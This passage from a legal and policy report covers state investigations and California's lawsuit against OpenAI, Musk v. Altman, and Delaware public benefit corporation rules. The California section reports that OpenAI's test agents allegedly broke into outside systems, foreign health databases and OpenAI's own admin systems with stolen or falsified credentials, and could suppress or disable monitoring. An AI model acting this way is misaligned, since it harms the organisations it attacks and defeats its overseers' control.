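| 3 August | 15 attorneys general | Letter demanding that OpenAI preserve evidence | Consumer protection and data privacy |
| 24 August | Alabama | Subpoena with 16 requests | Deceptive Trade Practices Act |
| September | California | Formal investigation, then a subpoena on 30 September | Not clear; the later lawsuit uses unfair competition and nuisance law |
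| 2 November (reported) | Delaware | Subpoena | Not clear |
| 16 November | California | Lawsuit | Unfair competition and public nuisance |

The June subpoena came before the incident and concerned possible harm to ChatGPT's users instead. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that OpenAI received it days after filing for a stock market listing. OpenAI confirmed that it had received the subpoena and promised to respond "constructively". The Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general for details that Saturday and had received no reply when it published. The public therefore learned of that inquiry from The Wall Street Journal and OpenAI, whereas anyone can read all 16 of Alabama's requests. Consumer law, like charity law, largely lets each attorney general decide whether to make such details public.

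### California's claims

The California Attorney General's Office announced the lawsuit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Attorney General Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on behalf of the people of California, accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Boone reported that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. California's suit appears to be the first by a state over the Hugging Face incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

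The state relies on two laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against something that endangers a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. A public nuisance is unlawful, so it can also count as unfair competition.

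The fraud claim covers two kinds of deception, according to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong. Bonta accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about the safety of its models. He also treats the agents' conduct as deceptive because they allegedly impersonated others and used stolen or falsified credentials to get into other organizations' systems. The second argument is more unusual, and a court may have to decide whether a company commits a fraudulent act when its software deceives somebody without any employee intending it.

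The claim about misleading statements may matter more for other developers. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI lacked the continuous, robust monitoring promised in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that framework and can change it, but once it has told the public about a safeguard, the state can argue that it deceived people by not providing it. Consumer law can therefore make a voluntary safety policy partly enforceable. The drawback is that a cautious company may respond by promising less.

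Bonta wants an injunction to change how OpenAI works, abatement of the nuisance (an order to remove the danger), the surrender of profits from the alleged practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 separate violations by each defendant for those incidents, the penalties would be $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions alleged in the Hugging Face attack, they would be $88 million, or about 0.01% of OpenAI's March valuation. A count based on misleading statements, or on the people who received them, could be far higher.

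Profits are also difficult to calculate because a model in testing has no customers. Unless the court counts violations very broadly, the injunction is the remedy most likely to affect OpenAI. A judge could order the company to isolate its tests properly or to let an outsider check them, which an attorney general cannot do by letter.

As the state's supervisor of charities, Bonta is supposed to protect charitable assets, but any penalty the Foundation paid in his lawsuit would come out of them. The Foundation would also bear part of the company's penalties through its shares. Bonta still had good reason to sue the Foundation, because it controls the company whose conduct is at issue and these sums would probably be small relative to its $167 billion balance sheet.

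### Why this isn't a charity case

The complaint's title page and Vinyas's summary both list only those two laws. So California doesn't appear to be suing OpenAI for breaching its duties as a charity or breaking the MOU, though the state could still use it as evidence.

Bonta's introduction to the complaint also reads like a case against an ordinary company. He calls OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business", writes that AI developers must act safely "like any business", and bases his argument on danger to consumers and the public, not on the charity's mission. Naming the Foundation as a defendant doesn't change this, since the Florida Attorney General's Office also sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and Florida had no part in the recapitalization. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida sued under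 its consumer law and for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation.

Bonta doesn't seem to have explained his choice of law, but the available remedies were probably a major reason for it. The MOU contains no penalties, and a charity case usually ends with orders to the directors or money returned to the charity. Neither would do much for an outside company whose systems OpenAI's models had entered.

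The consumer and nuisance claims should also be easier to prove than a breach of the MOU's mission-only rule on safety, because they don't depend on the directors' reasons. For a nuisance, the state has to show that the testing created a serious and unreasonable danger. It can prove deception by comparing OpenAI's public statements with its conduct. These laws also apply directly to OpenAI Group, which never signed the MOU, and they avoid the unsettled question of how far California's charity powers extend over a Delaware corporation.

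A win would also be more useful to the state because the same arguments would work against a developer not controlled by a charity, whereas a ruling on the Foundation's duties would apply to very few AI companies besides OpenAI.

Bonta may also have had a political reason. In October 2025 he said in a California Department of Justice statement that the concessions he had secured would ensure "safety will be prioritized". If he now accused the Foundation's board of neglecting safety, people would ask whether his agreement had been strong enough. Nothing public shows that this affected his decision, and the legal reasons are enough to explain it.

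They don't explain everything, though. Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding information from his office, and the MOU entitles his office to timely information about OpenAI's operations. A claim under that clause wouldn't require evidence of directors' motives, and a judge could order OpenAI to answer. The state may have decided that the claim would add little, since the lawsuit already lets it demand documents and question witnesses. But outsiders would have learned whether California thinks OpenAI is keeping the agreement, which neither side has said publicly.

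Charity oversight therefore played almost no visible part in the response to the most serious known failure at a company that a charity controls. Iowa and Alabama, which have no special authority over the Foundation, had acted on the incident by the end of August. California, which had spent about a year negotiating safety commitments, then sued under laws it could have used even if OpenAI had never been a charity. The private meetings may have achieved more than outsiders can see, but on the public evidence, California did not get the information it wanted through the commitments or base its lawsuit on them.

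A charity claim could still follow, because California's promise not to object to the deal depended on what OpenAI had told the state. If a court finds that OpenAI was already misleading people about its safeguards in 2025, Bonta could check whether the company gave his office the same assurances during the review. If it did, he would have a much stronger basis for reopening the deal than the incident itself, which happened months after he signed.

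### What the complaint made public

OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office of more than 80 losses of control, and the public learned of the figure when Bonta sued. He spoke of "80 known incidents" when he announced the case, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The number is hard to interpret without a list of the incidents, because "loss of control" might describe anything from an agent opening a website it shouldn't have to an attack on another company. In the complaint, Bonta describes a few of the worst cases, including unauthorized access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. He also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about, so the state may not have a full list either.

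The complaint also revealed that OpenAI's training pause ended six days after the company announced it. On 25 September OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models. News Made Clear's *California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach* (2026) connects the pause with a separate incident that month, in which an agent reached an external chatbot. OpenAI later told the state that the pause had ended on 1 October, one day after Bonta served his subpoena. The pause may have been long enough to fix a specific fault, but anyone who had read only the announcement could have thought in mid-November that training was still paused.

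None of this would have appeared in a Form 990. The Foundation's return for 2026 isn't due until 2027, and the IRS doesn't ask about model testing. The company could have included it in the MOU's yearly public report if it had published one.

The complaint also describes the investigation in unusual detail. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) focused on Bonta's claim that OpenAI had obstructed his office. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Normally nobody outside an investigation can tell whether a company is cooperating, but here the state had a reason to describe OpenAI's response because doing so helped justify the lawsuit.

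This description doesn't explain where the figure of 80 came from. If the subpoenas produced only public material and redacted messages about selected incidents, OpenAI may have given the number in a letter or a meeting. If it did so at one of the meetings the MOU requires, the agreement helped inform the public, though only through a lawsuit.

Disclosure of this kind has limits. Bonta chose the facts that helped his case, and he makes his allegations "on information and belief", which means the state believes them but may not know them firsthand. OpenAI had already published some of the material. Boone notes that Bonta used an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state used the report to argue that OpenAI's safety promises were false, which may lead other companies' lawyers to advise against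 similar disclosures.

The lawsuit gives California a much stronger way to get documents than its meetings do. If OpenAI refuses a proper request, the state can ask the judge to compel an answer. The public will see less than the state, because the parties exchange most evidence privately and can ask the court to seal what they file. A trial would reveal more, but the parties could settle long before one.

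### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

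If every careful developer has trouble containing its models, OpenAI can argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards. That would help it defend against the claim that its conduct was unfair. It would help much less against the claim that OpenAI misled people, because a false statement about a problem is still false if other developers have the same problem.

Pusateri's reply on the subpoenas was more general. Its word "constructively" is hard to reconcile with Bonta's "stonewall", but the two sides may be describing the same events. The lawsuit came less than seven weeks after the 30 September subpoena, which is a short time to review many sensitive technical documents. A list of known incidents should have been easier to produce, especially since OpenAI had already counted them. Vinyas thought the accusation "pretty damning" if true, because OpenAI was publicly promoting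 transparency about such incidents at the time.

Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court ruling on any of his claims had been reported by early December.

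## Musk v. Altman: what a private lawsuit over the charity brought out

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now controls its rival xAI, spent most of two years suing OpenAI over the charitable purpose that the attorneys general are supposed to protect. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. By then his lawyers had made public three things that the charity's tax returns did not contain: the size of one executive's fortune, figures for the old profit caps, and a list of Sam Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI.

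### Who else may sue over a charity

The attorney general brings most cases over charitable assets, but section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lets some other people sue. They include the charity's members, officers and directors, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and a "relator", a private person the attorney general authorizes to bring the case.

Few of these people are likely to sue OpenAI. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be challenging decisions they had helped to make. Directors who leave lose the right to sue, as OpenAI (2025) pointed out in a motion to end Musk's case before trial. The directors who left after dismissing Altman in November 2023 therefore could not have sued afterwards. Musk was a director and a member until February 2018, the year before OpenAI set up the for-profit arm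 he objects to.

Donors have a weaker position because courts traditionally held that people who give money to a charity can't sue over how it uses the money unless they kept a right to get it back. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust sue, partly because an attorney general can't watch every charity. In 2012 the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, added the settlor, the person who creates the trust, to those who can sue. Courts keep the group small to protect charities from harassment by people who merely disagree with them.

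### Musk's standing

Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, roughly 29% of the contributions OpenAI reported for those years. All of it went through other organizations. He first gave to YC.org, a nonprofit that passed donations on while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds, which let a donor take a tax deduction immediately and recommend afterwards which charities should receive the money. OpenAI argued that he lost any legal interest in the money once those organizations owned it.

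Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument on 15 January 2026 in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. Musk had recommended the gifts that the funds made to OpenAI, so she held that he could sue both as a settlor and as someone with a special interest. Otherwise, she wrote, far fewer charitable trusts would be enforceable.

She went further than earlier courts had. OpenAI said no court had let a donor to such a fund sue the charity that eventually received the money, and she didn't cite one that had. But under OpenAI's rule, a donor could attach conditions to a $38 million gift and lose the power to enforce them by choosing a common, tax-efficient way to pay.

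In a footnote to the ruling, Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that section 5142 doesn't apply to a charity incorporated in Delaware. She reasoned that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and did most of its work there. No court had addressed that kind of question during the attorneys general's review. Her decision doesn't bind California's courts, but the state could cite it if OpenAI ever challenged the state's authority.

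### Was there a trust to enforce?

Musk also had to show that his gifts had created a charitable trust. Under the *Restatement*, a gift to a charity creates one if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given on two conditions, that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and that it would make its technology open source. OpenAI replied that these conditions only repeated its own public commitments, which apply to every gift it receives.

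The judge answered that a purpose can be specific even if it matches the charity's mission, as when somebody gives a research hospital money for medical research. Her example shows that such a trust is possible, but she left for trial the question of whether Musk created one. Geeta Kohli Tewari, of Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't control a nonprofit's decision to convert, and compared the donor to a parent who wants to choose a grown child's career.

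Gonzalez Rogers had found the question just as uncertain in March 2025, when she refused to block the restructuring while the case went on. She called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She indicated that if the donations had created a trust, she would have been inclined to stop the nonprofit from giving up control. OpenAI dropped that plan two months later and completed a different restructuring in October 2025, six months before the trial.

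### What Delaware and California told the court

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told the court in a brief that her state was investigating OpenAI's plans, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Gonzalez Rogers was then considering Musk's request to block the restructuring. Musk welcomed the investigation but replied that Delaware had acted too late and couldn't protect his interests, as Mealey's reported in *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). He was right that protecting his interests wasn't Delaware's job, since Jennings represents the charity's beneficiaries.

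In April 2025, California refused a request from Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who worked for him, to become relators. OpenAI filed the state's letter with its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), the state wrote that the request didn't serve the public interest of Californians and that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets "for his own use". A relator normally has no personal stake in the result. In February 2025, a group led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for those assets.

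Musk asked the state to reconsider, and it refused in June. That left him to sue as a donor, so he had to prove that he had standing and had sued in time. Attorney General Rob Bonta was conducting his own investigation by then, and a parallel case run by a competitor could have complicated his talks with OpenAI.

### The Oakland trial

Musk first sued in California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He and xAI eventually brought 26 claims against OpenAI. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed about half of them early on, including those for self-dealing and breach of the directors' duties to OpenAI, and set aside the antitrust claims for a possible second phase.

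The trial began on 27 April 2026. The jury decided two claims that Musk had brought against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense). A third claim accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He also asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board.

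On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that both claims against OpenAI had been filed too late. They did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict immediately and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the charitable trust claim.

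The time limits ran from when Musk discovered the alleged wrong or should have discovered it. He said that was 2023, when Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment. OpenAI argued that any harm had happened before 2021 and had documents to support this. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

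Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He has a point, because nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI broke its promises. An appeal there often takes more than a year. Even if the court overturned the finding on timing, OpenAI could argue again that he never had standing.

The verdict doesn't stop the states from suing. California generally gives its attorney general ten years to bring a charitable trust case, so Bonta could probably challenge OpenAI's 2019 transfer of assets until 2029. Donors have less time, and the limit can start running when a charity publicly announces a change, so a donor may have only a few years from then to find out what the change means and sue.

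### What the evidence revealed about OpenAI

Brockman's private notes from 2017 drew the most attention. That September he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit structure, he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him. The judge thought a jury could read parts of the notes as evidence of an intent to deceive. The notes also show Brockman worrying about whether a plan was fair, and the jury never had to choose between these readings.

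Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). That is about 3.5% of the company at its March 2026 valuation. The nonprofit's 2024 tax return did not name the insiders with profits interests or give a current value.

The January ruling also made public facts that outsiders did not have when the states cleared the recapitalization three months earlier. In 2019 the nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit arm. Investors in that arm could then receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received its share of the remainder. Microsoft's later investments had their own caps on returns.

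| Year | Microsoft's investment | Most it could take out |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first, rising 20% a year from January 2025 |

At that rate the last cap would pass $370 billion after ten increases. So the longer OpenAI took to become enormously profitable, the less the nonprofit could expect to receive. This makes the October 2025 exchange look somewhat better for the charity than it did when outsiders knew only that the earliest investors could make 100 times their money.

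Another document concerned a restructuring plan that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. One of the plan's aims was to remove the nonprofit from "formal control" to reduce "private benefit risk", the risk that a charity endangers its tax exemption by serving private interests. The public first heard of such a plan in September 2024. OpenAI has said that its need for capital drove the restructuring, but this document suggests that tax law was also a reason.

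### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners

Altman has no direct shares in OpenAI, but he has invested in many of the companies it deals with. On 12 May Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Altman's largest holdings on the list at the end of 2025 were $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-aging drugs. By then he had sold his stake in Reddit, which was also on the list.

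Helion is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. Altman first invested in it in 2015 and was friends with its founders. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 Helion agreed to supply OpenAI with energy in the future. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and didn't sign the agreement. He was chairing Helion's board while spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing, according to GeekWire. He left Helion's board in March 2026, as the two companies explored a larger deal.

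OpenAI's directors knew about Altman's interest in Helion, and Microsoft has also agreed to buy power from the company, so Helion wasn't an odd choice of supplier. Altman's account is weak on timing. He stepped aside from the agreement in 2024, but he had already recommended Helion to a board that employed him as chief executive, and his recusal couldn't undo that.

The Cerebras case looks much weaker. Cerebras makes AI chips, and OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with it. Altman's stake was worth $3.2 million, so even if the deal doubled Cerebras's value, he would gain about $3.2 million, a small fraction of the value of his Helion holding. Altman testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in. He gave the most detail about Reddit, saying that the board had to approve the final terms and that other people were in the room with him.

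The week before Molo showed the list, a House committee had asked Altman about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. On the day Molo showed it, ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents closely before the company sold shares to the public.

### Would the Helion contract appear on Form 990?

A charity reports business transactions with insiders on Schedule L of its Form 990. OpenAI reported none for 2024, the year of the Helion agreement. This appears to be correct, because the contract would fall outside the schedule for three separate reasons.

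First, the schedule covers contracts made by the charity and by any subsidiary the tax system treats as part of it, but not those made by a separately taxed company. OpenAI's for-profit side almost certainly made the agreement, because it runs the computers that need the electricity.

If the nonprofit had signed the contract itself, the 35% threshold for insiders' combined ownership would have applied, because the other party was Helion, not Altman, who was one of the nonprofit's directors. Altman's $1.7 billion stake in Helion is the largest known conflict at OpenAI. At the $5.4 billion valuation Reuters reported, it would be about 31% of the company, just below the threshold. His position as Helion's chairman wouldn't count toward the threshold, but a relative or fellow director with another 4% or 5% would bring the total above 35%.

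Finally, the schedule covers payments made during the year, usually those of more than $100,000. Helion has no revenue yet, so OpenAI presumably paid it little or nothing in 2024. A promise to buy a lot of electricity in the 2030s might be very valuable to Helion's shareholders now, but the charity wouldn't have to report it until payments began.

Cerebras is a simpler case, since a $3.2 million stake is far less than 35% of a company that can take on a $10 billion contract.

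The rules for listed companies would reveal more. They generally require a company to disclose any deal above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, including its subsidiaries' deals. If OpenAI Group sells shares to the public, it would very probably have to describe a current deal with Helion. It might still leave out Cerebras, because an executive who owns only a small part of the other company usually doesn't count as having a material interest.

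### Relying on a private plaintiff

Very few donors could repeat what Musk did. He had given tens of millions of dollars, had some evidence that his gifts carried conditions, and could pay for years of litigation against a company whose motion listed eight lawyers from two large firms. A donor who had given OpenAI $100 for its general purposes would probably have lacked standing to sue.

What came out also depended partly on luck. Two days before the trial, Musk texted Brockman to see whether he was interested in settling. If they had settled, Altman wouldn't have had to answer questions about Helion in open court, and Zico Kolter wouldn't have testified there that his safety committee had delayed two models. The judge had already dismissed the self-dealing claim, so Altman's investments came up only in support of Musk's other claims.

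OpenAI called the lawsuit part of a "pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, and Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI for the benefit of his own AI company. Musk did have something to gain, because he had once proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and xAI was a plaintiff alongside him. His motives don't make Brockman's notes or the list of investments less genuine, but they influenced which questions his lawyers asked. An attorney general might have spent less time on what the founders promised Musk in 2017 and more on whether the nonprofit received fair value for its assets in 2019.

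The public also saw only part of the evidence. OpenAI blacked out much of its October 2025 motion, including what Musk had said under oath about when he became suspicious. Three months later the judge quoted some of that testimony in her ruling, including that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". She also allowed the two sides to keep other material sealed, noting that much of it wasn't relevant to the motions. She said she would reconsider if they used the documents at trial, but any that neither side chose to show the jury could stay sealed.

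## Public benefit corporation reports at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Elon Musk could take OpenAI to court over its charitable purpose only because he had given the charity money. OpenAI Group PBC, the company that the charity controls, also has a public purpose, as does Anthropic. Delaware's law on public benefit corporations leaves enforcement of those purposes to stockholders. The companies must send stockholders a report at least every two years, and stockholders who own enough shares can sue the directors. Musk's AI company, xAI, was a benefit corporation under Nevada law until it gave up that status in 2024, which the public learned more than a year later.

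### Why Delaware created the form

*The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (Alexander, 2016) describes how B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for good conduct, approached the committee that recommends changes to Delaware's corporation law about a new kind of company. Most members disliked the idea at first. They thought ordinary regulation was a better way to protect society, and they worried that directors with so many interests to consider could justify almost anything, including resisting a takeover that stockholders wanted. The governor and the secretary of state encouraged the committee to reconsider, and Delaware adopted its public benefit corporation law in 2013. Alexander, who chaired the committee, changed his mind, helped draft the statute and later joined B Lab.

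One argument that persuaded him concerned large pension and mutual funds, which own shares in most of the market. Such a fund gains nothing when one company makes money by pushing costs onto the others. If an AI developer saved money on security and its model then broke into other companies' systems, a fund that owned shares in all of them would pay for the damage. The fund would therefore have a financial reason to want the developer's directors to consider more than the developer's profits.

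### What the directors must do

Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute doesn't rank these, and Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020), in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a guide for lawyers, confirm that the named benefit has no priority. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain warned the attorneys general that OpenAI's new directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate gave them one. The certificate now does so for safety and security decisions, because both attorneys general insisted on it. On everything else, such as prices or lobbying, OpenAI Group's directors weigh the mission against profit like those of any other PBC.

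Directors have a lot of freedom in how they do this. Under the Delaware Code, they meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and isn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a PBC's safety staff ask for six more weeks to test a model, and the board gives them two because a rival is about to release something similar. If the directors read the staff's memo, had no private interest in the outcome and could give a reason that some sensible person would accept, they have met their duty, and a court wouldn't decide whether two weeks was enough.

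The directors would be in more trouble if they had never asked for the test results, because their decision would not have been informed. A director who also owned part of a company that needed the model early might not count as disinterested. But owning shares in the PBC doesn't create a conflict on its own, even if the shares are worth billions and would rise on the day of the release, so the most obvious financial reason for an AI developer's directors to hurry doesn't by itself count as a conflict.

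According to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, stockholders who sue have two main arguments. They can argue that the directors stopped pursuing one of the three interests, or pursued it so weakly that they were consciously ignoring it. Or they can accept that the directors pursued all three but argue that the trade-off was irrational. The first argument seems more promising, because if a board has stopped discussing the public benefit, its minutes will show that.

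Even directors who lose such a case are unlikely to pay damages. Unless they had a conflict of interest or the charter sets a stricter rule, a failure to balance interests doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith, so the company can excuse them from personal liability. The two lawyers expect a successful stockholder to get an injunction instead. In a case against an AI developer, an injunction may be the better remedy, since a court order to finish testing a model does more for the public than a payment to the company.

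All of this is still a prediction, because no Delaware court seems to have decided whether a PBC's directors balanced the required interests properly, though the law is 13 years old.

### The benefit statement

Under section 366 of the Delaware Code, the benefit statement must cover the interests of the people a PBC affects as well as its public benefit. It has four required parts:

- the objectives that the board has set
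- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress
- objective facts, based on those standards, about how well the company has done
- an assessment of its success

The board sets the goals, chooses how to measure them and reports the result, and nobody outside the company has to check any of it. The charter or bylaws can, but do not have to, require the company to use an outside standard, get a certificate from a third party, report more often or make its reports public.

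This works reasonably well when the benefit is countable. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo give the example of a company that exists to feed schoolchildren nutritious meals. Its board could aim to serve a million meals, adopt a recognized nutrition standard and report how many meals met it. A stockholder could then see whether the company had fallen short.

An equivalent measure for the long-term benefit of humanity is much harder to identify. An AI developer's board might count the safety tests it ran before each release, or the share of dangerous requests that its models refused. Both figures are useful, but a company could improve both every year while making the world more dangerous. Ortutay reports that experts think Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come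 if the public benefit became costly.

Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo advise companies to name a benefit that is fairly narrow, but broad enough that they don't have to keep amending the charter. They regard the named benefit as the part of directors' duty that can hold them to account, because "everyone the company affects" is too large a group to be much of a standard. OpenAI and Anthropic have both named a benefit to humanity, which is an even larger group. The two companies could hardly have described their ambitions honestly in narrower terms, but the breadth makes it difficult for a stockholder to prove that either has failed to pursue its stated benefit.

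Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* urged OpenAI to define in its corporate charter what safe artificial general intelligence means and what it would take to benefit everyone. A corporate charter is a public filing, so anyone could have compared the company's conduct with those definitions. The states instead obtained the mission-only rule on safety and a separate commitment to use the OpenAI Charter's principles. The rule governs what directors consider but doesn't define what result would count as success.

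### Private reports and public ones

According to Cooley GO, a law firm's guide for start-ups, some PBCs send their statement as a formal notice, and others as a letter from the chief executive or a slide deck for investors. All of these are acceptable if they contain the four parts. Young private companies tend to do the minimum and send the statement only to stockholders, while many mature ones include it in a public report on their social and environmental record.

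Cooley GO defends this flexibility as an easy start for companies with few staff. A company with ten employees might otherwise spend weeks on a report that hardly anyone reads, or choose not to become a PBC at all. The guide also warns that a misleading statement can lead to liability even if it goes only to stockholders. Privacy may also make directors more willing to admit that the company missed a safety goal.

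These arguments are good for a small company but weak for one worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which can easily afford to write a report and whose products affect many people who will never own its shares. Security is a better reason for an AI developer to withhold some information, but it justifies leaving out details of a vulnerability, not the whole statement.

Other states require public reports. B Lab's model law, which many states follow, requires an annual report, assessed against a third party's standard and posted online. California's version requires the annual public report described earlier. Minnesota requires benefit corporations to file their reports with the state, and those that don't can lose their status.

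Companies don't always produce the public reports they are required to. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by the business law scholar J. Haskell Murray, found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations it examined had complied. The study dates from when the legal form was new, and most of the companies were small, so the result is weak evidence of how a large company with a legal department would behave. It does suggest that a reporting duty without a penalty achieves very little, which makes Minnesota's approach attractive. Delaware combines the weaker features of both systems, since its statement can stay private and section 366 sets no penalty for failing to send one.

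### What it takes to sue

Under section 367, stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

For a large private company, the 2% rule is close to a ban on shareholder lawsuits. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in June 2026, so a 2% stake would be worth about $17 billion. An employee with $10 million in shares would have to persuade about 1,700 colleagues with equal holdings to join the case.

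A few OpenAI shareholders own enough to sue on their own. Microsoft held about 27% at the recapitalization, and SoftBank very probably qualifies too. Greg Brockman apparently also qualifies, with a $30 billion stake that comes to about 3.5%. Sam Altman has no direct shares, so he couldn't sue. Most of those who qualify either invested to make money or work for the company, and the law lets them sue for neglecting profit as well as humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed Anthropic's balancing duty among the issues raised by its planned share sale.

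The OpenAI Foundation is the exception. Its stake, now probably about 22%, is roughly eleven times what it needs to sue under section 367, and it has a charitable reason to do so. But most of its directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be suing themselves. The Foundation can also dismiss the company's directors, which is quicker than going to court. Its right to sue matters mainly because the attorneys general supervise the Foundation. They aren't stockholders, so they can't use section 367 themselves, but they could argue that the Foundation's directors breached their own duties by letting the company neglect its mission. Not For Private Gain makes a similar argument about the power to dismiss directors.

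Some lawyers have wondered whether an owner of the parent company could sue on a PBC subsidiary's behalf and so avoid the 2% rule. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo think such a suit is possible in theory but largely unworkable. This kind of suit wouldn't help at OpenAI, because the parent is a charity and has no stockholders.

Stockholders who own less than 2% may have another way to sue. Section 367 sets that minimum for suits to enforce the balancing duty, but OpenAI's mission-only rule forbids balancing in safety decisions. A stockholder with a single share could argue that breaking the rule breaches the certificate, and that the 2% minimum doesn't apply to such a claim. No court appears to have considered this argument, and OpenAI would surely contest it.

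Shareholders can bring a case with a much smaller holding once a company goes public. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) gives the company's value at the offering price, 2% of which would be about $30 billion. The listing lowered the threshold to $2 million, which 200 people could meet together by holding $10,000 each. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97, so about 20,600 of them would have been enough.

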